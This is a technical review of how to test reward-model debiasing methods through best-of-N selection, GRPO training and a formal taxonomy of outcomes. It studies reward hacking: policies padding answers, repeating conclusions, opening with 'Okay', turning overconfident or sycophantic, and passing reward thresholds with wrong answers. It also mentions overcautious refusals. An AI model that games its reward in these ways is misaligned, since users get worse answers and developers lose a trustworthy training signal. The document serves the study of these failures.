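After the calibration, Skywork-Qwen-8B had a within-prompt correlation of −0.138 on AlpacaEval. That looks negligible, since it means that score and length share only about 2% of their variance, but selection magnifies it. Suppose that the scores and lengths of the responses to a prompt follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. A response that is one standard deviation above average in score is then, on average, ρ standard deviations above average in length. The expected shift in length is therefore

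ρ × expected top score = −0.138 × 2.34 ≈ −0.32,

so best-of-64 selects responses about 0.32 standard deviations shorter than average. The shift would be 0.24 at N = 16 and 0.39 at N = 256. Before the calibration, the same reward model's correlation of 0.065 would have selected responses 0.15 standard deviations longer than average. If the standard deviation is 100 words, the calibration has turned an excess of 15 words into a shortfall of 32.

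The approximation is least reliable for the very highest-scoring responses, which are the ones best-of-N selects. It is useful for judging whether a correlation is worth worrying about, but the tester should also measure the length of the selected responses directly.

### Whether the picks are better

On GSM8K a tester can check whether the selected answers are correct. The table gives the percentage that were.

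| Reward model | Original | LOESS | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 32.8 | 32.3 | 36.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 71.5 | 67.9 | 71.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.9 | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 65.8 | 66.2 | 65.7 |
| Mean | 62.1 | 61.2 | 62.8 |

Each change in the mean comes almost entirely from one reward model. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 3.6 points with LOESS, and DeBERTa gained 3.6 with the projection. Each of these differences is about 29 of the 807 problems, and none of the other differences exceeds five problems. As a good correction should, the projection helped the one reward model with a strong length bias on these problems and left the other four, which had little to correct, about as accurate as before.

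LOESS raised the within-prompt correlation with length by similar amounts in AllenAI-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B, but only AllenAI-Llama-8B lost much accuracy. The correlation is therefore a sign of possible harm but doesn't measure how large the harm is.

AlpacaEval's instructions have no single right answer, so a language model compared the responses chosen by each corrected reward model with those chosen by the original. The win rates are adjusted statistically for length, and a value above 50% favours the correction. With the projection, the win rate was 54.4% for DeBERTa and between 51.5% and 51.8% for the three Skywork models, but only 46.2% for AllenAI-Llama-8B. With LOESS, the win rates ranged from 48.2% to 51.2%, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's rose to 48.7%.

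The projection failed on one model even though it brought that model's correlation almost to zero. The cause may be the direction, which Fein and colleagues built for AlpacaEval from the two longest and two shortest responses to each prompt, not from rewrites of the same answer. It may therefore have captured quality as well as length. The win rates are also less certain than the GSM8K results because, as Fein and colleagues point out, the adjustment for length is estimated across all prompts and may be wrong for the responses to any one of them.

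### BiasReducer at three values of N

Liu and colleagues tested BiasReducer, which edits the reward head to counter several cues, by selecting the best of N responses, with N set to 16, 64 and 256. Two policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote the candidates, and RM-Mistral-7B chose among them before and after the edit. The researchers selected the edits on one set of prompts and tested them on another. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, rated the quality of each pick from 1 to 10 and flagged picks that were substantially longer than the request warranted. The table shows the results.

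| Policy | N | Quality | Flagged as too long | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 4.84 → 4.97 | 65% → 55% | 246 → 221 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 4.82 → 4.85 | 64% → 55% | 253 → 220 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 4.96 → 4.97 | 65% → 59% | 265 → 228 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 4.16 → 4.39 | 70% → 57% | 263 → 225 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 4.54 → 4.58 | 72% → 57% | 263 → 218 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 4.43 → 4.49 | 74% → 62% | 267 → 225 |

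The edit made the selected responses 10% to 17% shorter and never lowered their rated quality. The quality gains were small, and close to zero at N = 256, but Liu and colleagues achieved their goal in this test of reducing superficial biases without harming quality.

Testing several values of N shows whether a bias grows with selection pressure. As N rose from 16 to 256, the selected Qwen3-4B responses lengthened from 246 to 265 words before the edit, but only from 221 to 228 words after it. The share of selected responses flagged as too long still rose by about 4 points for both policies between N = 64 and N = 256, so some preference for padding may remain.

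The comparison lacks a row for N = 1, a randomly chosen candidate. Without it, readers can't tell whether the edited reward model is neutral about length or prefers answers shorter than average. Adding the row would take very little work, since the candidates already exist.

The judge also checked responses for unsupported confidence, but the best-of-N results cover only quality, verbosity and length, so they would not show whether the edited reward model had begun to favour confident answers instead of long ones. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the selected responses. They also recommend using at least two starting policies from different model families, as Liu and colleagues did, because the correlations between cues can differ between policies.

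### What selection cannot reach

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so changes in their scale don't affect it. When Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction from one of the Skywork reward models, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 shrank from 20.2 to 5.2, while accuracy barely changed. If all the score differences had shrunk in the same proportion, best-of-N would pick the same responses, but in training with the same β, the reward differences would have only about a quarter as much weight relative to the KL penalty.

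More seriously, best-of-N can choose only among responses the starting policy already writes. It can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of N, because N·u^(N−1) never exceeds N. In the earlier example, training raised the share of padded answers from one in a thousand to about three in four. Best-of-64 would have a padded answer to select on only about 6% of prompts, and best-of-256 on 23%. Best-of-N would need almost 700 responses per prompt to pick a padded answer even half the time.

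## Stress test 2: training a policy against the reward

Training can raise a response's probability by far more than best-of-N, which can raise it by at most a factor of N. At each step the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely at the next step, so small advantages compound. If a habit appears in one response in 10,000 and each update multiplies its odds by 1.05, then 200 updates multiply them by about 17,000, and the habit ends up in 63% of responses. Best-of-64 could select a response with the habit on fewer than 1% of prompts, because on the rest none of the 64 samples would contain it.

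Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. As in best-of-N, only reward differences between responses to the same prompt matter.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

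Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the best-of-64 test. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. For each value of λ, they did four runs with different random seeds. Each run lasted 600 steps and used prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

They then asked each policy 1,000 short-answer trivia questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers against the reference answers. The AUC in the table is the probability that the policy stated more confidence in a random correct answer than in a random wrong one. To measure sycophancy, they challenged the policy's answers and counted how often it abandoned a correct one.

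| Measure | Starting policy | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes at λ = 8. Accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU held steady, and sycophancy showed no consistent trend. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty moved optimization from length to confidence.

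The results support a weaker version of this claim. The policy became more overconfident mainly because its answers became less accurate. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, with 0.15 of the increase coming from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence.

The penalty at λ = 8, which caused the clear harm, was also stronger than needed to cancel the length that training added. Training without a penalty added only 12 tokens, partly because responses were capped at 256 tokens during training, whereas training with λ = 8 left responses 22 tokens shorter than before any training. At λ = 4 the policy ended close to its original length, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to establish with four seeds.

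### Could shorter answers explain the loss?

Lamparth and colleagues measured length on UltraFeedback prompts, so it isn't known whether the TriviaQA answers also became shorter. If they did, that alone could have lowered accuracy, without any change in how the policy treats confidence. Writing a sentence before answering may help a model recall something useful, and the judge may reject a very short answer, such as a surname alone.

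The policy may also have refused more often, which would count as a wrong answer. Lamparth and colleagues consider this unlikely but did not measure the refusal rate. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which policies trained with the same kind of length penalty began to give overcautious refusals, though the only evidence for this was examples.

Steady accuracy on MMLU is compatible with both explanations, because its answers are single letters, which no penalty can shorten. The drop in AUC is also compatible with both, because a judge that rejected some clipped but correct answers would lower the AUC too. However, TriviaQA calls for brief answers anyway, so there may have been little text to cut.

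To check whether brevity explains the loss in accuracy, the tester could instruct the λ = 0 policy to answer as briefly as the λ = 8 policy does and measure its accuracy again. If accuracy fell to about 0.41, brevity would explain the loss, and the penalty would have removed something useful. If it stayed near 0.56, training must have changed something besides length.

Nobody has directly tested whether the policy was exploiting a reward for confidence, either. Lamparth and colleagues suggest testing this by regressing the reward on stated confidence among responses to the same prompt, with length held fixed. They also cite an independent audit of this reward model, which found that it rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that a language-model judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations from officials. The audit did not cover confidence, but it shows that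 the policy had other cues to exploit.

### Correcting too little and too much

A length correction can push a policy in either direction, depending on its strength. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using a value network rather than a preference reward model to provide the reward. They first trained this network on the verdicts of an automatic answer checker to predict the probability that a response would end in a correct answer, then froze it and used its prediction at the last token as the reward. The results may not carry over to rewards learned from preferences, but the answer checker provides an objective measure of quality.

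The network was biased against longer responses. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, length and score had a correlation of −0.43. In an early run trained on the uncorrected score, the policy's responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps. Over the same period, its accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 points, while the average score rose far above the share of correct answers.

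To correct the bias, Li and colleagues sorted responses into ten groups by length. Within each group, they measured how far the correct responses scored from the average for all correct responses, did the same for incorrect responses, and averaged the two differences. Subtracting this average from the scores removes the average effect of length among responses with the same outcome. It keeps the difference in scores that arises because long responses are more often wrong, which the LOESS calibration would have treated as bias.

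Four runs used the corrected score directly as the reward and differed in how much of the correction they applied. In the table, the correction's strength is its typical variation among eight responses to a problem, divided by the score gap between correct and incorrect responses. Accuracy is measured on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems on which the starting policy scored 21.2%.

| Strength | Steps | Change in length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Cut off at the token limit |
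|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% | 5% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% | 23% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 26% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% | 97% |

The policy wrote shorter responses without a correction and longer ones with the full correction. Each correction strength had only one run, and runs with stronger corrections lasted longer, so training time may explain part of the trend, though it can't explain the change of direction.

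The full correction should have removed the average effect of length from the responses used to fit it. Yet the policy kept writing longer responses until almost all of them hit the 5,120-token limit. This is probably because Li and colleagues fitted the correction only on finished responses, whereas the policy moved towards unfinished ones. They also used no KL penalty, so nothing in the reward kept the policy near its starting point.

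Stopping the same run at step 110 would have made the correction look excellent. The policy scored 29.2% at that step, above the 25.0% peak of a policy trained directly on the answer checker. (Adjusting for the luck of picking the best of many noisy evaluations lowers the 29.2% to 25.7%.) By the end of the run, its score had fallen well below the starting policy's.

Repetition was a better warning sign of the decline than length. The policy had started to repeat its conclusion, and the number of times a response stated its own answer rose from 1.8 to 68. Across checkpoints, this count had a correlation of −0.87 with held-out accuracy, compared with −0.51 for length. The average score stayed within 0.075 of the share of correct answers throughout the run, and the randomness of the policy's output hardly changed, so neither gave any warning. Li and colleagues found the repetition by inspecting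 responses, and a list of cues drawn up before training would probably not have included it.

### Capping the reward

Li and colleagues responded to these failures by replacing the continuous reward with a threshold:

reward = 1 if score − length correction > 0.52, and 0 otherwise.

They chose the threshold on 512 responses from the starting policy, so that the share earning a reward matched the share with correct answers. The rule agreed with the answer checker on 93.4% of those responses. Under the continuous reward, the policy can earn more by changing the length of a response until its score rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Under the threshold, both versions earn 1, so the policy gains nothing from the change.

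A cue can still raise the reward if it lifts a response over the threshold, so the length correction is still needed with the cap. In a run with a threshold but no correction, responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by about 4 points. In three runs with both, which lasted between 310 and 378 steps, average length stayed within 13% of its starting value. One of these policies averaged 41.1% on four tests, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained on the answer checker and 40.0% for the starting policy.

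The threshold did become less reliable during training. At the start, the share of responses that earned a reward exceeded the share of correct ones by at most one percentage point. By step 300 the gap was about 5 points, so the policy was slowly learning to pass the threshold with wrong answers. When Li and colleagues used the answer checker for half the rewards, the gap ended at 1.3 points. Without such checks, a longer run might need a new threshold from time to time.

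This remedy is hard to apply to a preference reward model because preference data leave an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt. A single threshold could be trivial to pass on some prompts and impossible on others. A developer could instead set a threshold for each prompt from the scores of several responses by the starting policy. The cap also discards the difference between an adequate answer and an excellent one, which matters more for an essay than for an arithmetic problem.

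### Penalties written during training

A developer can also look for new exploits while training continues, instead of limiting how much reward an exploit can get. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) introduce a method for this, called Dynalize, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to patients in counselling conversations and writing short stories. A reward model trained on psychologists' preferences scored the replies, and one trained on readers' preferences scored the stories.

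Dynalize repeats the following steps:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for bad habits among the high-scoring ones.
2. It describes a habit as a penalty that a judge can check on a single response. At most one new penalty joins the list each time, and only if the habit appears in responses to at least two prompts.
3. A smaller language model checks every new response against the list, and each penalty that applies lowers the reward by 0.5.
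4. A penalty leaves the list once none of the responses in a step trigger it.

Without penalties, both policies' rewards kept rising while their quality declined. Baldo and colleagues measured quality with separate benchmarks, in which a language model grades whole counselling conversations from 1 to 6 and stories from 0 to 100.

| Task | Training reward | Peak quality | Final quality |
|---|---|---|---|
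| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The habits were odd. Almost no counselling replies began with "Okay" at first, but about 60% did by the end of training on the reward model alone. With Dynalize, the share rose similarly until a penalty covering such openings took effect. Almost all the stories came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some habits also spread to the reasoning that the policy writes before its answer, although the reward model does not score that reasoning. In story writing, the share of reasoning traces that named the prompts' source, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

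An opening "Okay" is harmless in one reply and becomes a fault only when most replies start that way. A test on controlled pairs would therefore struggle to classify it as a bias, since a reader has little reason to mind the reply with "Okay" or the one without it. The tester has to look at many of the policy's responses together.

Dynalize can penalize an exploit only after it has spread. The size of its benefit is also uncertain, because the counselling comparison rests on one run with Dynalize and one without, and the language model that wrote the penalties also graded the conversations. Two other language models also scored the Dynalize run higher at the end, by 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 from the original grader. But no psychologists rated the conversations, and some of the penalties target things counsellors do on purpose, such as restating what a patient has said.

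Training on longer exchanges did not prevent the problem. Baldo and colleagues had the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient, so that the reward model's input would include the policy's repetitions. Quality still rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

### Retraining the reward model on its exploits

Once training has exposed exploits, retraining the reward model against them seems the natural repair. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. They took high-scoring replies from training that triggered no penalty and paired each with a reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one. They added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% before.

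A policy trained on the new reward model alone rose and then declined in quality in the same way. In a second run, Dynalize wrote 15 penalties against the new reward model's exploits. Baldo and colleagues describe these exploits as mostly different from the earlier ones, but about half look similar. The similar ones include asking several questions at once, offering a menu of answers and restating the patient's words before a question. Asking several questions at once appears in the language model's instructions as a typical exploit, which may explain some of the repetition.

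Some of the new exploits were replies of one or two words, such as "Night." Most of the habits on the original list were forms of padding, so retraining may have taught the reward model to favour very short replies. Controlled pairs for each habit would show whether the new reward model still rewarded it, no longer rewarded it or now penalized it. Without them, the experiment shows that retraining did not stop reward hacking, but not how much of the old bias survived or how much bias was new.

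### Training on an edited reward head

Liu and colleagues got a more favourable result with BiasReducer, which edits several cues out of the reward head before training. They used GRPO to train the two policies from their best-of-N test against the same reward model, with and without the edits. Claude Sonnet 5 was again the judge and this time also flagged sycophancy.

| Policy | Training reward | Quality | Verbose | Sycophantic | Words |
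|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting policy) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (starting policy) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Training on the edited reward lowered verbosity by about 15 points and sycophancy by 4 to 8 points compared with training on the original. Quality rose for one policy and stayed the same for the other. The drop in both cues is encouraging, because if the policies had substituted one cue for the other, one would have fallen while the other rose.

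Under the edited reward, Qwen3-4B still became more verbose than it was before training, though far less so than under the original reward, while Llama-3.2-3B became less verbose. The edited reward may therefore still encourage or discourage verbosity in at least one policy, although rewarding quality alone could also change verbosity.

BiasReducer covers seven cues, but these results report only length, verbosity and sycophancy. They leave out confidence, hedging, formatting, and emoji and exclamation marks. Confidence is the most important omission because it rose in the length-penalty experiment. A general quality rating might also miss the kind of loss seen in that experiment, since a judge that doesn't check facts can give a good rating to a fluent wrong answer to a trivia question. The results also give one number for each policy, without showing how much it would vary between runs.

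### How to run the test

The tester needs at least three policies: the starting policy, one trained on the original reward, and one trained on the debiased reward. Comparing the two trained policies shows what debiasing changed, including any drift in cues other than the one removed (off-target drift). Comparing the policy trained on the debiased reward with the starting policy shows whether training still made the removed cue more common, though by less than the original reward did, or made it less common.

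As with best-of-N, the tester should repeat the comparison with a starting policy from another model family, because Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same debiased reward can help one starting policy and harm another. The tester should also train with a partial correction. If half the correction improves quality but the full correction lowers it, the developer has overcorrected and can reduce the strength. If every strength lowers quality, the cue probably carried information that the reward needed.

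One run per reward is not enough. In the length-penalty experiment, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 ran from 0.29 to 0.52. Each run used 1,000 questions, so question sampling can explain only a small part of that width, and the four runs must have differed by many percentage points. A tester who trained one policy could have seen almost no loss or a severe one. Even with four seeds, the standard error was about 6 points, so the test could easily miss a true loss of 5 points.

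Training should continue well past the point where quality first peaks, with regular evaluations. If debiasing has shrunk the scale of the reward, the policy moves less from its starting point, which makes the debiasing look effective for every cue. Recording the spread of the scores and the KL divergence lets the tester compare policies that have moved equally far. It also helps to state whether the algorithm divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, because doing so cancels any change in scale.

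Training a policy against the reward can take a lot of compute. Li and colleagues needed 264 to 388 GPU-hours for each run of 300 steps, because responses to mathematics problems are long. Lamparth and colleagues reduced the compute for their twelve runs by training a small set of added weights and limiting responses to 256 tokens. Short responses are practical for a first test, but they also restrict how far a bias towards length can grow.

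Besides length, confidence and sycophancy, the tester should log formatting and hedging. Confidence should be measured both by the probability the policy states and by the tone of its ordinary answers, because one can change without the other. A fixed list would have missed "galactic" and the repeated conclusions, so someone should also read responses to many prompts from late in training, or have a language model search them for shared patterns. If the policy writes out its reasoning, the search should include that too.

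The measure of quality must be independent of the reward model and the rules used to correct it. Automatically checkable answers are the best option where they exist, preferably including questions that need more than a single-letter answer. For open-ended tasks, the tester can use several judges from different developers and have people rate a sample. Comparing answers of similar length, as well as overall averages, helps distinguish a policy that has become worse from one that has only become too brief.

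## Reading the results together: which outcomes can be told apart

Controlled pairs, probes, best-of-N and policy training often give results that seem to disagree. A reward model may pass on controlled pairs while a policy trained against it becomes more confident, or a probe may recover length perfectly from a reward model that no policy exploits. To combine such results, Lamparth and colleagues define the possible outcomes of debiasing by what happens to optimized policies, then prove which measurements can distinguish those outcomes.

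### Six outcomes

The definitions compare two policies. Both start from the same language model and use the same KL coefficient β, but one maximizes the original reward and the other maximizes the debiased reward. Two differences between them decide the outcome:

- *Change in true reward*: how much better or worse the second policy's responses are on average, by the standard the developer really cares about.
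- *Off-target drift*: how much the average of each spurious cue differs between the policies, leaving out the cue that the developer removed.

| True reward | No drift in other cues | Drift in at least one other cue |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful removal | Success with drift |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

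A sixth outcome, dependence on the choice of audit data, can accompany any of the other five. It means fitting the same correction on different audit data would change the outcome.

Lamparth and colleagues simulate a case in which the reward contains the term ℓ + ℓ², where ℓ is length in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. The reward rises with length for most responses but falls with length for short ones. Fitting the length correction on audit responses of average length gives a weight of 1. Subtracting this correction lowers true reward and changes confidence, which counts as harmful bias substitution. Fitting it on audit responses that are 1.5 standard deviations shorter gives a weight of −1.4, so subtracting the correction adds credit for length. True reward and confidence both rise, and the same method counts as success with drift.

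The definitions have a gap, because removal can count as a success even if the removed cue doesn't become less common. In the example counted as a success at removing a length bias, the formulas imply that average length rises by 0.7 standard deviations. A developer therefore also needs to report the change in the removed cue.

### A linear example

With a linear reward, the outcomes are easy to calculate by hand. Suppose the original reward is

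0.5 × length + 0.2 × confidence + quality,

and the true reward is quality alone. Among the starting policy's responses to a prompt, all three are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Length has correlation ρ with confidence and τ with quality, confidence and quality are uncorrelated, and β is 1.

The optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(reward/β). Consider the length term by itself. The starting density of length is proportional to e^(−ℓ²/2), so the new density is proportional to

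e^(−ℓ²/2) · e^(0.5ℓ) = e^(0.125) · e^(−(ℓ − 0.5)²/2).

This is the same bell curve with its mean moved from 0 to 0.5. The factor e^(0.5ℓ) depends only on length, so the mix of responses at any given length stays as it was. In that mix, confidence averages ρ times length and quality averages τ times length. The length term therefore raises average confidence by 0.5ρ and average quality by 0.5τ. The other terms of the reward add shifts of their own, which are the same before and after the edit. Removing length from the reward changes the averages by

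length: −0.5, confidence: −0.5ρ, quality: −0.5τ.

Confidence falls by 0.3 if ρ is 0.6, and rises by 0.3 if ρ is −0.6. The table lists the outcome for six starting policies.

| Starting policy | ρ | τ | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | Successful removal |
| B | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.2 | Success with drift |
| C | −0.6 | 0.4 | +0.3 | −0.2 | Bias substitution (harmful) |
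| D | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | Overcorrection |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |
| F | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | Bias substitution (harmful) |

The reward model and the edit are the same in every row. All the scores on the audit data are also the same, because the audit uses a fixed set of responses that does not depend on the policy the developer later trains.

Longer answers after training also don't prove that the reward still favours length. In the example with starting policy F, training on the edited reward makes responses 0.52 standard deviations longer, although the weight on length is zero. Credit for confidence contributes 0.12 of this and credit for quality 0.40, because this policy's confident answers and good answers both tend to be long.

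### Why audit scores cannot identify the outcome

The impossibility theorem of Lamparth and colleagues generalizes the table. They construct four starting policies for which the original scores, debiased scores, cues and true rewards on the audit data are identical, yet the outcomes are successful removal, success with drift, bias substitution and overcorrection. A tester therefore can't distinguish these cases using any statistic computed from the audit data alone, such as ranking accuracy, a win rate or the correlation between reward and length. Even knowing the true reward of every audit response doesn't help, because it doesn't reveal whether the starting policy's longer answers tend to be better or more confident.

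Real starting policies seem to differ in this way. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who described a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault. Among responses to the same prompt, and after adjusting for differences between models, those endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. But in two of the eight models, endorsing responses were not shorter on average. Removing a reward for length could therefore increase sycophancy in most of these models but not all. The link between length and endorsement is only an association, and a language model classified which responses were endorsements.

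Benchmark developers have reached a similar conclusion from experience. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for training a good policy. It advises developers to reuse the recipe behind a top-scoring reward model in their own setup instead of taking the finished model. How well accuracy predicts policy performance also depends on the prompts used to measure it. In the experiments of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much poorer guide to which reward model would train the better policy than accuracy on prompts from the training set. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 even correlated negatively with policy performance.

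The theorem shows that misleading cases exist, but not how common they are. Lamparth and colleagues also point out an exception. If the audit responses come from the starting policy itself and the developer knows β, the developer can weight each response by e^(reward/β), normalize the weights within each prompt, and estimate the optimized policy's averages without training it. This works only when the optimized policy stays close to the starting policy. If rewards are normally distributed, n weighted responses are about as informative as n × e^(−2 × KL) responses from the optimized policy, where KL is the divergence between the two policies. At a divergence of 0.5 nats, 10,000 responses to a prompt are equivalent to about 3,700. At 3.2 nats, roughly the divergence of best-of-64, they are equivalent to about 17.

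Tests that use only rankings also cannot detect changes in the scale of the scores, which removing a cue can increase or decrease. Suppose length has a weight of 0.5, confidence and quality each have a weight of 1, and length correlates at −0.6 with confidence and −0.4 with quality. Removing length then raises the standard deviation of the reward from 1.12 to 1.41, because length had partly cancelled the other two terms. To compensate, the developer would have to raise β by about a quarter. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after debiasing, or rescaling the debiased scores to the original spread.

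### What measuring the policies settles

Their matching positive result is that a developer can always assign the correct outcome given the average true reward and the average of every spurious cue under each of the two optimized policies. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined using exactly these averages. The theorem shows which averages to measure, but it assumes away most of the difficulty of measuring them.

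True reward is the hardest part to measure. Developers have to use an imperfect substitute, and the outcome they find can depend on which one they pick. In the experiment that trained policies with a length penalty, accuracy fell sharply on TriviaQA and stayed level on MMLU, so the same result counts as harmful substitution if judged by TriviaQA and as neutral if judged by MMLU.

The list of spurious cues matters as much. If quality falls because the policy has started to exploit a cue that isn't on the list, the drop meets the definition of overcorrection. The developer might then weaken the correction when the problem is another bias.

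Averages can also miss drift, since a policy may become more confident about medicine and less confident about programming with no change overall. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they track only averages, but argue that length, confidence and sycophancy biases are mostly shifts in the average. Breaking the results down by type of prompt can reduce the risk of missing drift.

The definitions also ignore the direction of drift. With starting policy F, removing length makes the policy less confident, which most developers would welcome, yet the outcome counts as bias substitution. In the proof of the impossibility theorem, confidence falls or stays the same in all four cases, although reversing the sign of one correlation would produce a case in which it rises. A tester should record the sign of every drift and decide in advance which direction is harmful.

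An outcome can be labeled bias substitution even when the drift toward confidence did not cause the loss of quality. In the linear example, the change in confidence depends only on ρ and the change in quality only on τ. Starting policies C and D lose the same amount of quality because their longer answers were better. Policy C also becomes more confident, so its outcome is bias substitution, but removing the reward's credit for confidence would not restore the lost quality.

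Finally, both policies in the comparison have been optimized. If optimizing against the original reward lowers quality by 5 points and optimizing against the debiased reward lowers it by 2, the change in true reward is +3 and the outcome counts as a success. Only a comparison with the starting policy would show that both policies got worse.

### Thirty published mitigations

Lamparth and colleagues applied their definitions to 30 published works on removing biases from preference learning, including those on patterning, the information-theoretic method and the difference-of-means edit. None reported the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed.

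| Effect on the policy's true reward | Works | Outcomes still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Fell in at least one setting | 5 | In that setting, overcorrection or harmful substitution |
| Rose on the measure used | 12 | Successful removal, success with drift, or a harmful substitution that the measure missed |
| Not measured, or not separable from other changes | 13 | Nearly all |

A drop in just one setting is enough to put a method in this group. The edit by Fein and colleagues, whose lead authors include Lamparth, is in the group because it made one of five reward models worse in the best-of-64 test, although it improved the other four. The group also includes a length penalty that Park and colleagues (2024) added to direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In one setting, the penalty lowered the win rate on summaries from about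 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues described the drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

Quality rose in twelve works, but only three of those tracked any relevant cue in the policy's responses. All three tracked length, and one also tracked refusals of harmless requests, which rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points. None of the 30 works measured the policy's confidence.

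Results for ODIN, which uses an extra head to separate length from the rest of the reward, show how much can depend on the setup. Its developers found that it improved policies at the same response length. When Bu and colleagues implemented it on other data, its policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%. A third team measured a win rate of 12% for ODIN and 19% for the ordinary policy, but ODIN's policy also did worse than the starting policy, so the team's implementation may have failed.

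The survey shows what researchers report, not how often debiasing fails, and many of the twelve may well have succeeded. Lamparth and colleagues also introduced the standard, so earlier researchers could not have aimed for it. BiasReducer, which the survey does not include, comes closer than most to meeting it, but its policy tests left out confidence and tracked only cues that the method targets.

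### A decision procedure

The following steps adapt the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues and add checks for the gaps above.

1. Before testing, write down the cues, the harmful direction for each, the measure of quality, and the smallest change in each that would matter. Automated searches such as that of He and colleagues can suggest cues for the list, but the tester must measure those cues again in the optimized policies' responses.
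2. Test the debiased scores on controlled pairs. If the cue still affects them, revise the intervention before going further.
3. Choose at least two starting policies from different model families, including the one that the developer plans to use. Among each policy's responses to the same prompt, measure how the removed cue correlates with quality and with the other cues. These correlations help to predict the drift.
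4. For each starting policy, run best-of-N with both rewards, then train on both.
5. Calculate the difference between the two optimized policies in quality, the removed cue and every other cue, with a 95% interval for each.
6. Compare each interval with its tolerance band, the range of changes too small to matter. Count the measure as changed if the whole interval lies outside the band on one side, unchanged if the whole interval lies inside, and undecided otherwise. Assign an outcome only when nothing that affects it is undecided.
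7. If quality fell, repeat the test with weaker corrections. If nothing changed, measure the KL divergence between the two policies to find out whether the edit had any effect on what the policy writes. To test for dependence on audit data, fit the correction again on data from a different source, such as human instead of machine preferences.

Lamparth and colleagues instead use a default band of 1.96 standard errors, for 95% confidence, so any change smaller than the noise counts as no change. This makes it easier for a small study to find no drift. For example, if confidence appears to rise by 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.25, the result counts as unchanged under their rule. With a fixed tolerance of 0.1 it is undecided, which is fairer. They also offer a band set as a fraction of the original average, which avoids this problem.

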